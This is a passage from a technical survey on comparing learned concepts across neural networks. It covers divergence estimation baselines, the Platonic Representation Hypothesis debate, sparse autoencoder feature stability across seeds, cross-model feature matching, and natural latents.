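If we know one distribution exactly, only the other sample contributes to the floor, which is $(k-1)/2n$. *Monte Carlo convergence of rival samplers* (2013) describes the Miller-Madow correction, a standard correction of this form that counts only occupied bins. According to the paper, it is too crude for estimating KL because it is the same for any two histograms with the same number of occupied bins, however evenly the values are spread.

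The approximation is rough when bins hold few values. If 50 bins are equally likely, 100 values put an average of two in each, and about seven bins stay empty. Empty bins can make KL infinite unless we smooth the counts. *Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016) analyses an estimator that adds a constant $c$ to every bin count of the second sample. For two samples of 100 from the same 50 equally likely bins, the average result depends heavily on $c$:

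| Constant added to each count | Average KL (true value 0) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 0.000001 | 2.2 |

Large smoothing constants do well here because they pull the second histogram towards equal bins, and the true distribution is uniform. They do badly on uneven distributions. If all the values fall in 5 of the 50 bins, adding 1 to every count moves 30% of the second distribution into the other 45 bins, which alone adds 0.36 nats to the divergence.

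Bin width also affects the score. With 100 values in each sample, the formula gives a floor of 0.09 for 10 bins and 1.99 for 200. Wide bins reduce this noise but may hide a real difference, as merging cats with dogs did. A single extreme value can also hide a difference if the bins divide the whole range equally, because it may widen them until nearly all the other values share one bin.

Comparing several neurons jointly requires far more data. With 10 bins per neuron, lowering the floor to 0.1 takes about 90 values in each sample for one neuron, 10,000 for three and 10 million for six. Methods without bins have the same difficulty. *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (2026) notes that KL estimators depend on estimating a density, and that the sample size needed for this generally grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

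### The Platonic hypothesis

The best-known dispute about baselines concerns whether networks are becoming more alike. In 2024, Minyoung Huh, Phillip Isola and two colleagues at MIT argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained with different data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects. In the hypothesis, images and text are the shadows, and the networks come to represent the world that produces them.

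"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives several reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation if there is one, and training tends to favour simple solutions. The paper also describes an idealized case in which convergence is exact. Some networks learn by distinguishing inputs that occur close together in time from inputs that don't. The similarities that such a network learns approach the logarithm of how many times more often two events occur together than chance would predict. If every event produces one image and one caption, and neither loses any information, these co-occurrence rates are the same for images and text, so a network trained on the images learns the same similarities as one trained on the captions. Real captions lose information, which may limit how far the representations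 can converge, as the paper notes.

The main evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, with language models processing the captions and vision models processing the pictures. Language models that predicted text better had more nearest neighbours in common with the vision models. The paper also compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks were more alike.

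### What survives calibration

In February 2026, Gröger and colleagues argued that part of this trend comes from the size of the models. Stronger models usually have wider layers, and width raises the baseline of CKA. The numerator of linear CKA adds up the squared covariance between every neuron in one layer and every neuron in the other. Squares can't cancel out, so even chance covariances accumulate. For independent noise with unit variance, the expected total is

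$$\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1},$$

where $d_x$ and $d_y$ are the widths and $n$ is the number of inputs. After normalization, two noise layers of equal width $d$ have a CKA of about $d/(n+d)$. In the Wikipedia comparison, the ratio of width to inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8, which for pure noise would give baselines from about 0.16 to 0.89. Neighbour overlap has a baseline of $k/(n-1)$, which doesn't depend on width. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, it is just under 0.01.

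Depth inflates scores in the same way that searching 768 neurons for the closest match does. Researchers often don't know which layers correspond, so they compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Comparing a 24-layer model with a 32-layer model also gives 768 candidates. In a simulation with pure noise, Gröger and colleagues found higher maximum scores for models with 128 layers than for models with two.

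Their correction repeats the whole search in every shuffle. They apply the same random order to all the layers of one model, recompute the score for every pair of layers, and keep the highest. Let $\tau$ be the threshold that about 5% of these maximum scores exceed. The calibrated score is

$$\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right),$$

where $s$ is the highest score with the correct pairing. If $\tau$ is 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2, and anything up to 0.5 becomes zero. A perfect score is still 1. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then choosing the best pair doesn't work, because the choice inflates the result again.

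Gröger and colleagues repeated the Wikipedia comparison with 12 language models and 17 vision models (204 pairs). For each measure, they correlated the similarity score with the language model's rank in predicting text.

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a correction for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Neighbour overlap, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
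| Neighbour overlap, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

After calibration, most of the trend in CKA disappears, while the trend in neighbour overlap hardly changes. CKA was still significantly above chance for all 204 pairs, so the models are globally similar, but there is much less evidence that this similarity increases with capability. The models also shared neighbours for the same inputs, but the distances to those neighbours differed. When Gröger and colleagues used a version of CKA that depends on exact distances between very close inputs, most pairs scored no better than chance.

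They therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, because networks that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours.

### Replies to the recalibration

Shi and colleagues replied that the calibration can remove a real trend. The chance level of a maximum over layers increases with the number of directions in which a model's activations vary, so the correction is larger for models with more such directions. For example, if a small model has a raw score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.30, and a large model has a raw score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50, their calibrated scores are 0.29 and 0.20, so the small model now scores higher.

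Calibration similarly changed the trend in CKA with model size for the LLaMA-1 family of language models, from 0.68 to −0.85. Shi and colleagues could predict this drop from properties of the individual models, without measuring their agreement with vision models. When they compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of each language model, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its original direction. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. This seems right, because the raw trend in CKA is poor evidence for global convergence and the lack of a calibrated trend is poor evidence against it.

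A second reply concerns what "global" means. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that neighbour overlap ignores exact distances while CKA depends on them, so the two differ in more than scale. The paper introduces a global measure that also ignores exact distances. It links all the inputs in each network by a minimum spanning tree, the set of connecting links with the smallest total length, and counts the links that the two networks' trees share. This overlap was significant for all 204 pairs after calibration and generally increased with model size.

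However, Shi and colleagues note that a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88% of those shared by the vision and language models. The other shared links were more common than chance would predict, but showed no established trend with model size. The trees therefore add only a little evidence of global convergence beyond what neighbour overlap provides.

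Calibrated global agreement may also be easier to find between models of the same kind. *The Cross-Architecture Substrate* (2026) reports that vision models still agree after the calibration under both linear CKA and neighbour overlap.

A month before the recalibration appeared, Isola defended the general approach in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026). He acknowledged that the question was far from settled, but said that common features explain more than differences do: "The endeavor of science is to find the universals." Alexei Efros, who had advised three of the four MIT researchers, thought they were wrong. He objected that the Wikipedia captions and pictures had been chosen to contain very similar information, unlike most data.

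### The choice of probe set

Efros's objection applies to any probe set, because we can only measure differences between networks on properties that vary in it. Suppose the probe set contains only cats and trucks, so every animal is small and every vehicle is large. Network C, which lost the concept of size, then appears to have both of A's concepts, because we can predict size perfectly from "animal". Adding dogs and cars reveals the difference between the two networks.

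The agreement score also depends on the number of inputs. *Back into Plato's Cave* measured the neighbour overlap between a vision model and a language model on increasingly large collections. With 10 neighbours, the overlap was 0.135 for 1,024 captioned pictures and 0.008 for 15 million. In a small collection, a car's nearest neighbour in both models may be the only other car. In a large one, the nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same make of car for the language model.

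When the number of neighbours was set to 1% of the collection's size, the overlap stayed about the same. Shi and colleagues argue that the drop is therefore at least partly an effect of scale, since ten neighbours cover a much smaller region of a larger collection. But pairs of models that both processed images, or both processed text, kept an overlap of 0.35–0.62 in the larger collections, so the drop is good evidence that this vision model and this language model share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

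The way a probe set pairs its inputs can also change the agreement score. *Back into Plato's Cave* tested collections with up to 12 generated images for each caption. An image's nearest neighbour was then often another image for the same caption, while a caption's nearest neighbour had to be a different caption. Overlap fell as the number of images per caption rose, although the models hadn't changed.

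The choice of capability test also affects the conclusion. The same paper extended the Wikipedia comparison to 55 language models. The original trend partly held when the researchers measured capability by text prediction or common sense. When they used tests of reasoning and knowledge, the trend predicted the newer models' alignment less accurately than guessing their average.

### The threshold for calling two concepts the same

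A count of shared concepts requires a threshold, and changing the threshold can change the count greatly. You et al. showed this for distances by testing the same models under three settings. They started with neighbours that both models agreed on and reduced the weight of each pair according to how much the two models' distances differed. Under a tolerant setting, where a 10% difference reduces a pair's weight to 0.91, the calibrated agreement was 85.6% of its original value. It was 39.2% under a stricter setting, where the same difference reduces the weight to 0.39, and 5.8% under the strictest, where the weight is almost zero.

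A stricter threshold can only reduce the weights, so some decline was inevitable. But the increase in agreement with model size also weakened, so the threshold affected the trend as well as the level.

Statistical significance doesn't solve this problem. A p-value measures how surprising a score would be by chance, so with enough inputs even slight agreement is significant. Testing every pair of neurons in two layers of 768 takes 589,824 tests, and a threshold of p < 0.05 would give about 29,000 matches by chance alone. As with layers, we can correct for this by repeating the search for the best match in every shuffle and comparing the real best matches with the shuffled ones.

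A useful threshold also needs a reference for good agreement, and *Back into Plato's Cave* used pairs of vision models. It correlated the ranks of all the distances in two models, a method related to Laakso and Cottrell's, and found values of about 0.82–0.95 for these pairs. Pairs of one vision model and one language model reached only 51–58% of that level, but 83–92% when agreement was measured with CKA. Reporting several thresholds and measures is therefore safer than giving one percentage of shared concepts.

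### A procedure for measuring agreement

A sound measurement requires six decisions, which researchers should make before seeing the scores.

1. Common space. Choose outcomes that mean the same thing in both networks, such as shared inputs or concept labels. The probe set should vary the properties of interest independently, and a second probe set can show whether the result generalizes.
2. Matching rule. Decide whether concepts may share partners, split or remain unmatched. Match on one set of inputs and compute the final scores on another, so that a match can't score well merely because it fits the first set by chance.
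3. Divergence. JS is a reasonable default when neither network is the reference, and KL when one is. State the direction, logarithm, number of bins and smoothing constant.
4. Null. Shuffle the pairing of inputs and repeat every later step, including the choice of layers and the matching. For histograms, pool and split the samples instead.
5. Ceiling. Train each network again from a different random start and measure the agreement between runs. For SAE features, also train several SAEs on the same network. If the average divergence is 0.80 for shuffled inputs, 0.10 between repeated runs and 0.24 between the two networks, the networks are (0.80 − 0.24)/(0.80 − 0.10), or 80%, of the way from chance to the ceiling.
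6. Uncertainty. Recompute the score on random subsets of the inputs and report the range. Subsets without repeats are safer for neighbour overlap, because two copies of an input are each other's nearest neighbours in both networks. For a claim about architectures or training methods, also report the range over several trained networks of each kind, since more inputs can't show how much the result depends on a particular training run.

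## Do separately trained networks learn the same concepts?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found only 30% agreement between two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B. The two SAEs differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. If SAEs trained on two different models match on 30% of their features, that does not by itself show that the models learned different concepts. Researchers who extract features from each network separately and match them afterwards need to know how well two SAEs agree on a single network.

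### Two dictionaries from one network

Each SAE feature has two vectors. The encoder vector determines which inputs activate the feature, and the decoder vector is the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction. Two SAEs trained on the same layer use the same coordinates, so we can compare their vectors directly using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

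Paulo and Belrose matched features with the Hungarian algorithm, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They called a feature shared if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. This threshold allows angles of up to about 46°, but it is far above chance. In a layer with 768 dimensions, the closest of 32,768 random directions to a given vector would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15 with it.

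SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on the small open language model Pythia-160M with different seeds, shared 42% of their features. The similarities fell into a high group and a low group, so the result doesn't depend much on the exact threshold for counting a feature as shared. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight SAEs.

Many of the unmatched features still seemed meaningful. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well (0.865 out of 1). Its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 to it and a very different description. A single SAE can therefore miss features that a person would consider real concepts.

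The overlap fell with larger dictionaries and with more active features per input, and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE usefully divides up activation space but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model uses.

### How consistent can features be?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, were more optimistic. They argued that researchers should routinely report how well features agree between training runs, and that suitable methods can make this agreement high. Their measure finds the best one-to-one matching $M$ between two dictionaries of $n$ directions and averages the absolute cosines:

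$$\frac1n\max_M\sum_{(i,j)\in M}|\cos(a_i,b_j)|.$$

On Pythia-160M, the score was about 0.80 for TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ largest coefficients for each input. The share of matched features can be much lower than this average. If half the pairs had a cosine of 1 and half had 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass a threshold of 0.7. Song and colleagues also chose the settings that gave the highest agreement, so 0.80 is a best case.

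Common features matched more closely than rare ones. The average cosine was 0.51 for features that activated at most 2.4 times per million tokens (words or pieces of words) and 0.96 for the most frequent group. Features with similar directions also tended to have similar meanings. A language model rated the similarity of paired features' descriptions from 1 to 10, and its ratings averaged 8.3 for pairs with cosines above 0.58 and 1.7 for pairs with cosines below 0.11.

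Song and colleagues also used a theorem on when a sparse dictionary is unique. Suppose that every activation is an exact sum of at most $k$ features, and that no two different sets of $k$ coefficients produce the same activation. With enough suitable examples, any two dictionaries that reproduce the data must then be identical apart from the order and scale of their features. But the number of examples in the theorem is

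$$k\binom{n}{k}^2,$$

which is more than $10^{360}$ for 16,384 features with 64 active at a time. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem can't guarantee that SAEs trained on a real language model will agree.

A simulation showed that two SAE dictionaries can disagree even when both are accurate. The data had 80 true features, and each dictionary had room for 160. The dictionaries matched the true features with an average cosine similarity of 0.95 but matched each other with only 0.77. Because the dictionaries had spare entries, several directions could match one true feature well, and different runs learned different ones.

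### Unstable features in a recurring subspace

An average over two or three runs doesn't show which features are unreliable. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder vector whose cosine similarity to that feature's was at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of them and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable.

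The shares varied with the type of SAE. Explained variance is the fraction of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. The ReLU SAE below penalizes the sum of its coefficients instead of fixing how many are active, and JumpReLU learns an activation threshold for each feature.

| SAE | Average active features | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |
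| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 4% |

The ReLU SAE was more stable than the TopK SAE that had nearly the same explained variance. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU more stable, but Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent. One likely reason is that the ReLU SAEs trained by Song and colleagues had many features that almost never activated, which lowered the average. The ReLU SAEs in the table had almost no unstable features. So neither type is always more consistent, and a ceiling measured with one type shouldn't be used for another.

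Unstable features had little effect individually. They activated on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To compensate, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, but removing the stable ones still damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more. Unstable features also tended to respond to surface patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

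However, the unstable features had some structure. Together, they occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones. Their effective rank (roughly, the number of dimensions a set of vectors uses) was 59–65% of the layer's width, compared with 80–81% for the stable features. The main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features also approximated another's well. Two runs may find the same subspace but describe it with different individual directions, as Li and colleagues had suggested for neurons. The unstable features' subspaces still have about 450–500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so sharing one is much weaker agreement than sharing a feature.

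Gerasimov and colleagues tested the explanation on artificial data with 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, while the other 20 lay in one plane. Across SAEs trained with different seeds, the features for the 80 reappeared almost every time, but those for the 20 did so only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs found the plane but learned different directions within it. This shows that a crowded subspace is enough to make features unstable, though the researchers acknowledge that other mechanisms may operate in real language models.

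More training didn't eliminate unstable features, whose share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. When the SAEs were trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share collapsed. Automatically generated descriptions of the features could still score well, so a convincing description is poor evidence that a feature will reappear.

### Similar performance with different features

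Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) examined whether SAEs that reconstruct a network equally well have found the same features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, they varied the amount of training data instead of the seed. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million, using the matching rule from Paulo and Belrose. The figures below are for Google's Gemma-2-2B. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that limits the number of active features across a batch of inputs instead of for each input.

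| Training tokens | BatchTopK: same partner from both vectors | BatchTopK: shared with reference | ReLU: shared with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 47% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, but only 2% of the BatchTopK features were shared. A small divergence between the model's outputs with two different SAEs would therefore be weak evidence that the SAEs contain the same features.

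Matching features by encoder and by decoder also gave the same partner long before the directions became similar. In one pair with an average cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, the feature from the smaller run responded to medical topics, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code.

Even these percentages may be too high for SAEs with different seeds. In two of the paper's three example pairs, both features have the same position in their dictionaries; in one pair, for example, both are number 2,782. This would be very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same random weights.

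### Features in crowded regions

Training dozens of SAEs to identify the stable features takes a lot of compute. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Lim, Dasari and colleagues tried to predict stability from a single run. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70m with three seeds at three values of $k$. They called a feature stable if it had a match in both other SAEs and unstable if it had a match in neither. After a billion tokens, 64% of features were stable at $k=64$, 56% at $k=128$ and 3% at $k=256$. Most features at $k=256$ never activated, but even among those that did, only about 16% were stable.

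The best single predictor of a feature's stability was crowding, the average cosine between the feature and its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary. Lim and colleagues measured accuracy as the probability that a predictor ranks a random stable feature above a random unstable one, so 0.5 is chance. Crowding scored 0.82, activation frequency scored 0.61, and six statistics together scored 0.87. The test left out features that matched in only one of the other SAEs, which probably made prediction easier.

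Crowded features were more stable than isolated ones, which Lim and colleagues had not expected. They had thought that every run would easily find an isolated feature, while a crowded region would allow more choice. To check whether the result was an artefact of dense dictionaries, they randomly rotated one of the dictionaries, which preserves the crowding but destroys the correspondence between runs. After the rotation, no pair reached a cosine of 0.7, and crowding no longer predicted which features had the closest matches.

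Stable features and their matches activated on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the next-best candidates had correlations of at most 0.03. This shows that the stable matches are real, and that crowded features weren't matched just because many directions were nearby. Lim and colleagues also see it as evidence against explaining their result by a shared subspace. However, Gerasimov and colleagues proposed the shared subspace to explain unstable features, which this check didn't cover, so both findings could be correct.

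Both studies trained every SAE on the same data in the same order. SAEs trained on differently ordered data might agree less, so the true ceiling on agreement between independent runs may be lower.

### Matching features across language models

Decoder vectors from different models have different coordinates and often different lengths, so their cosines don't measure agreement. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, instead paired features by their activations on the same text:

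1. Run the same text through both models and correlate every feature in one with every feature in the other, token by token. The models must divide text into tokens in the same way.
2. Pair each feature with its most highly correlated partner.
3. Discard pairs that respond mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no keyword in common among their top five tokens, and pairs that reuse a partner.
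4. Put the decoder vectors of the remaining pairs in the same order and compare their geometry.

In the last step, Lan and colleagues compared how features are arranged relative to one another, as earlier work had done for inputs. For example, if "king" is close to "queen" and far from "Tuesday" in one dictionary, their partners in the other should be arranged similarly. They measured this similarity with SVCCA and with a rank correlation of the distances between features, which is much like Laakso and Cottrell's method. For the null baseline, they shuffled the pairs.

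Between middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and the larger Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for shuffled pairs. The distance correlation was only 0.195, though still far above its baseline of 0.0004. Even between Gemma-1-2B and a version of itself fine-tuned to follow instructions, the distance correlation was only 0.25, with an SVCCA of 0.84. So 0.195 may be fairly close to the highest value achievable in practice.

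Groups of features on the same subject also tended to match. The table gives SVCCA scores for one pair of layers from Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m and one from Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, with the average for shuffled pairs in brackets.

| Subject | Pythia models | Gemma models |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.59 (0.05) | 0.46 (0.06) |
| Calendar | 0.65 (0.07) | 0.54 (0.07) |
| Nature | 0.50 (0.12) | 0.30 (0.11) |
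| Countries | 0.72 (0.14) | 0.39 (0.17) |
| People and roles | 0.50 (0.15) | 0.66 (0.15) |
| Emotions | 0.83 (0.15) | 0.60 (0.12) |

The score for countries in the Gemma models was the only one not clearly above chance (p = 0.07). That group had just 21 features, and smaller groups have higher baselines.

These results are good evidence that some features have similar relations to one another in different models. They don't measure what share of concepts the models have in common, because the filtering typically kept only about 20% of the pairs. The shuffles kept the selected features fixed, so they tested the pairing but not the selection.

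The quality of the SAEs had a large effect on how many pairs survived. Comparisons that used SAEs trained on 100 million tokens kept only 2–4% of pairs, while those that used public SAEs, some trained on about 8 billion tokens, kept 20–30%. A control in which one SAE came from a Pythia-70m with random weights kept about 1%. Its SAEs were trained on only 100 million tokens, so 2–4% is a fairer reference than 20–30%. The control's low geometric scores are better evidence than the low share of pairs kept that the similarity depends on what the models learned.

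A shared seed may inflate some of the agreement. Lan and colleagues used SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for Gemma 2. DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed. This is a particular concern when the two layers have the same width, as in Lan and colleagues' comparison of Gemma-2-9B with its fine-tuned version, because the SAEs may then have had identical starting weights.

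### Sparse codes and shared neighbours

We can also compare SAEs without pairing their features. Each SAE gives an input a sparse code, which is the list of its coefficients for that input. If two networks represent the same concepts, inputs with similar codes in one should have similar codes in the other, even if the features are in a different order.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, tested this on captioned photographs with 24 models, including language models, image models and models trained on both. Those trained on both provided two representations each, for a total of 30. The researchers trained a TopK SAE with 16,384 features on each representation and discarded features active on more than 10% or less than 0.001% of the inputs. They compared the overlap of the ten nearest neighbours for the sparse codes with the overlap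 for the original, dense activations.

The sparse codes had a higher overlap for most pairs, especially when one model processed images and the other text. Most exceptions were pairs of models that processed the same kind of data. But with 100 neighbours in samples of 1,000 inputs, the overlap consistently fell. Bangachev and colleagues suggest this is because a tenth of the sample is no longer a local neighbourhood. Sparse codes therefore show more agreement about which inputs are closest, but not about the wider arrangement.

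Sparsity may not be the only reason for the improvement. Subtracting each network's average activation and rescaling also increased the overlap for every pair, without an SAE. Comparing sparse codes with these adjusted activations would show how much sparsity contributes.

Masked autoencoders are image networks that learn by filling in missing parts of photographs. Their dense activations have unusually little neighbour overlap with those of other networks, but the sparse codes removed most of this gap. Masked autoencoders may therefore represent many of the same concepts as the other networks but give them different strengths, as network D does with A's size feature.

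Bangachev and colleagues also tested whether the features of two networks were statistically independent. They found the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity in activations, then shuffled the inputs of one network and repeated the matching. The real scores exceeded the shuffled average by thousands of standard deviations. This rules out independence, but with so many inputs it doesn't show how many features match.

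Their explanation is that every network represents an input as a sum of directions for its attributes, plus noise. The attributes are the same for all networks, but their directions and strengths differ. If the noise comes from limited training data, networks should agree more about common words than rare ones. They did, and the drop in agreement was roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt f$, where $f$ is a word's frequency. The error of an average of $f$ samples follows the same pattern. Two networks may therefore disagree about a rare word because neither has learned it well, even if they share the concepts needed to describe it.

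### Missing concepts or unreliable tools?

Partial agreement has two main explanations. The networks may share most of their concepts but the SAEs recover them unreliably, or the networks may group the same inputs into different concepts.

Both runs in each seed experiment use the same network, so the differences between their features show that unreliable recovery is common. The gains from longer SAE training and the results for masked autoencoders also support this explanation. Further evidence comes from *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026), which predicts that a small SAE will find the most common features and that larger ones will keep these and add rarer ones. The paper tested this by training SAEs of different sizes on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had matches in all five larger sizes, up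 to 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. A feature missing from one SAE may therefore appear in a larger one or one trained on other text.

Peng and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a network has a unique set, or dictionary, of basic features. No other dictionary of the same size can describe the network exactly with as few features active at once, and any smaller dictionary would need at least twice as many active for some inputs. But this proof and the uniqueness theorem used by Song and colleagues both exclude the crowded planes in the simulation by Gerasimov and colleagues, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. Different combinations of features can therefore produce the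 same activation, so there may be no single correct list of features to recover in these planes, even within one network.

The best evidence for real differences comes from methods that don't need a second dictionary. Kondapaneni and colleagues tried to predict one vision model's concepts from another's full activations and failed for a few important ones, such as hands lifting a barbell. This failure can't be due to an unreliable SAE on the second network, although a linear prediction could miss a concept that the network represents nonlinearly. The evidence is weaker for the language models, because the unmatched features could come from the networks, the SAEs or the filtering.

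Researchers could separate the explanations by training several copies of each network and several SAEs on each copy, all with the same settings. They would then use one rule to match features by their activations on shared text. Suppose 60% of features match between SAEs on one copy, 55% between copies of the same network, and 53% between different networks. Nearly all of the disagreement would then come from the SAEs. If only 20% matched between different networks, the networks themselves would probably differ.

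The features that appear in nearly all of network A's SAEs and none of B's are worth testing further, by checking whether a regression on B's full activations can predict them on new inputs. If it can, B contains the information but its SAEs don't give it a separate feature. Otherwise, B either lacks the concept or represents it in a form that the regression can't detect.

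## When is translation between two sets of concepts guaranteed?

Two models can make the same predictions with different internal variables. No observation can then show which internal structure is right, or whether a term in one model has a counterpart in the other, a problem popularized by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked in *Natural Latents* when a counterpart must exist anyway.

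They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same world. Suppose both models describe flowers in a field, where $X_1$ is a flower's colour and $X_2$ its height. The models agree on the probability of every combination of colour and height. Each model also contains a latent, an unobserved variable that explains the observations. Alice's latent might be the species, while Bob's might be something Alice has never thought of. Under what conditions is Alice's latent a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses?

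### Mediation and redundancy

A latent $\Lambda$ mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$ if $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once we know $\Lambda$. *A visual guide to natural latents* gives the example of a field of short red tulips and tall yellow sunflowers. Colour helps to predict height across the whole field, but not among the tulips alone or the sunflowers alone, so species mediates between colour and height. The bias of a die mediates between its rolls in the same way. If we don't know the bias, a six makes later sixes more likely, because it is evidence that the die is biased towards six. Once we know the bias, earlier rolls don't help to predict later ones.

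A latent is redundant if we can work it out from $X_1$ alone and also from $X_2$ alone. Species is redundant here because we can work it out from either the colour or the height. We can't work out a die's bias from a single roll, but we can get a good estimate from 500, so Wentworth and Lorell treat the first 500 of 1,000 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as the other.

A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives nearly the same temperature, and once we know the temperature, the detailed state of one chunk gives almost no further information about the state of a distant one.

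Real latents usually meet these conditions only approximately, and KL divergence measures the error. For mediation, it compares the actual distribution with one in which $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $\Lambda$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(X_1,X_2,\Lambda)\,\|\,P(\Lambda)P(X_1\mid\Lambda)P(X_2\mid\Lambda)\big)=I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda).$$

The result is the mutual information that remains between the observables once we know the latent. For redundancy, the error is $H(\Lambda\mid X_i)$, the average uncertainty about the latent after we see one observable. This is also a KL divergence, from the joint distribution of two identical copies of $\Lambda$ to that of two independent guesses of $\Lambda$ from $X_i$. If $X_i$ leaves two equally likely values for $\Lambda$, the copies always agree but the guesses agree only half the time, and the divergence is 1 bit.

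Suppose half the flowers are tulips, and one tulip in a hundred is yellow. Height still reveals the species, but colour leaves an average uncertainty of 0.04 bits about it, so species is an approximate natural latent.

### Why a mediator determines anything redundant

Suppose Bob's latent mediates between colour and height, but knowing its value leaves us unsure whether a flower is a tulip or a sunflower. We could then identify the species from the colour, which would help us predict the height even though we already knew Bob's latent. This contradicts the assumption that the latent mediates, so the latent must determine the species.

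Wentworth and Lorell prove the approximate version with diagrams. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* uses entropies instead, which makes the proof shorter. Let $R$ be the redundant latent and $\Lambda$ the mediator. We can split the uncertainty about $R$ into the part that $X_1$ resolves and the part that it doesn't:

$$H(R\mid\Lambda)=I(R;X_1\mid\Lambda)+H(R\mid X_1,\Lambda).$$

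The last term is at most $H(R\mid X_1)$, since extra information can't increase average uncertainty. The other term is at most $I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)+H(R\mid X_2)$, because $X_1$ can't tell us more about $R$ than it tells us about $X_2$, plus whatever $X_2$ leaves uncertain about $R$. Together,

$$H(R\mid\Lambda)\le I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)+H(R\mid X_1)+H(R\mid X_2).$$

The uncertainty about $R$ given the mediator is therefore no larger than the mediation error plus the two redundancy errors.

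This guarantees that Bob's latent determines Alice's if hers is natural, because a natural latent is redundant and Bob's latent mediates by assumption. If Bob's latent is natural too, each determines the other. *A visual guide to natural latents* gives an example in which Bob divides the flowers into "snarks" and "boojums", with slightly different limits of height and colour from Alice's tulips and sunflowers. Almost no flower falls between the two sets of limits, so a snark is a tulip and a boojum is a sunflower.

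### Why no other latent has the guarantee

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that Alice's latent must be redundant if it is a function of every latent Bob might use. Bob may use any latent that mediates between colour and height. Colour itself mediates, because once we know a flower's colour, learning it again tells us nothing more about height. Height mediates for the same reason. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of colour alone and also of height alone, which makes it redundant.

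The converse assumes that Alice's latent mediates. Otherwise, her latent could be a constant, which is a function of any latent Bob uses but explains nothing.

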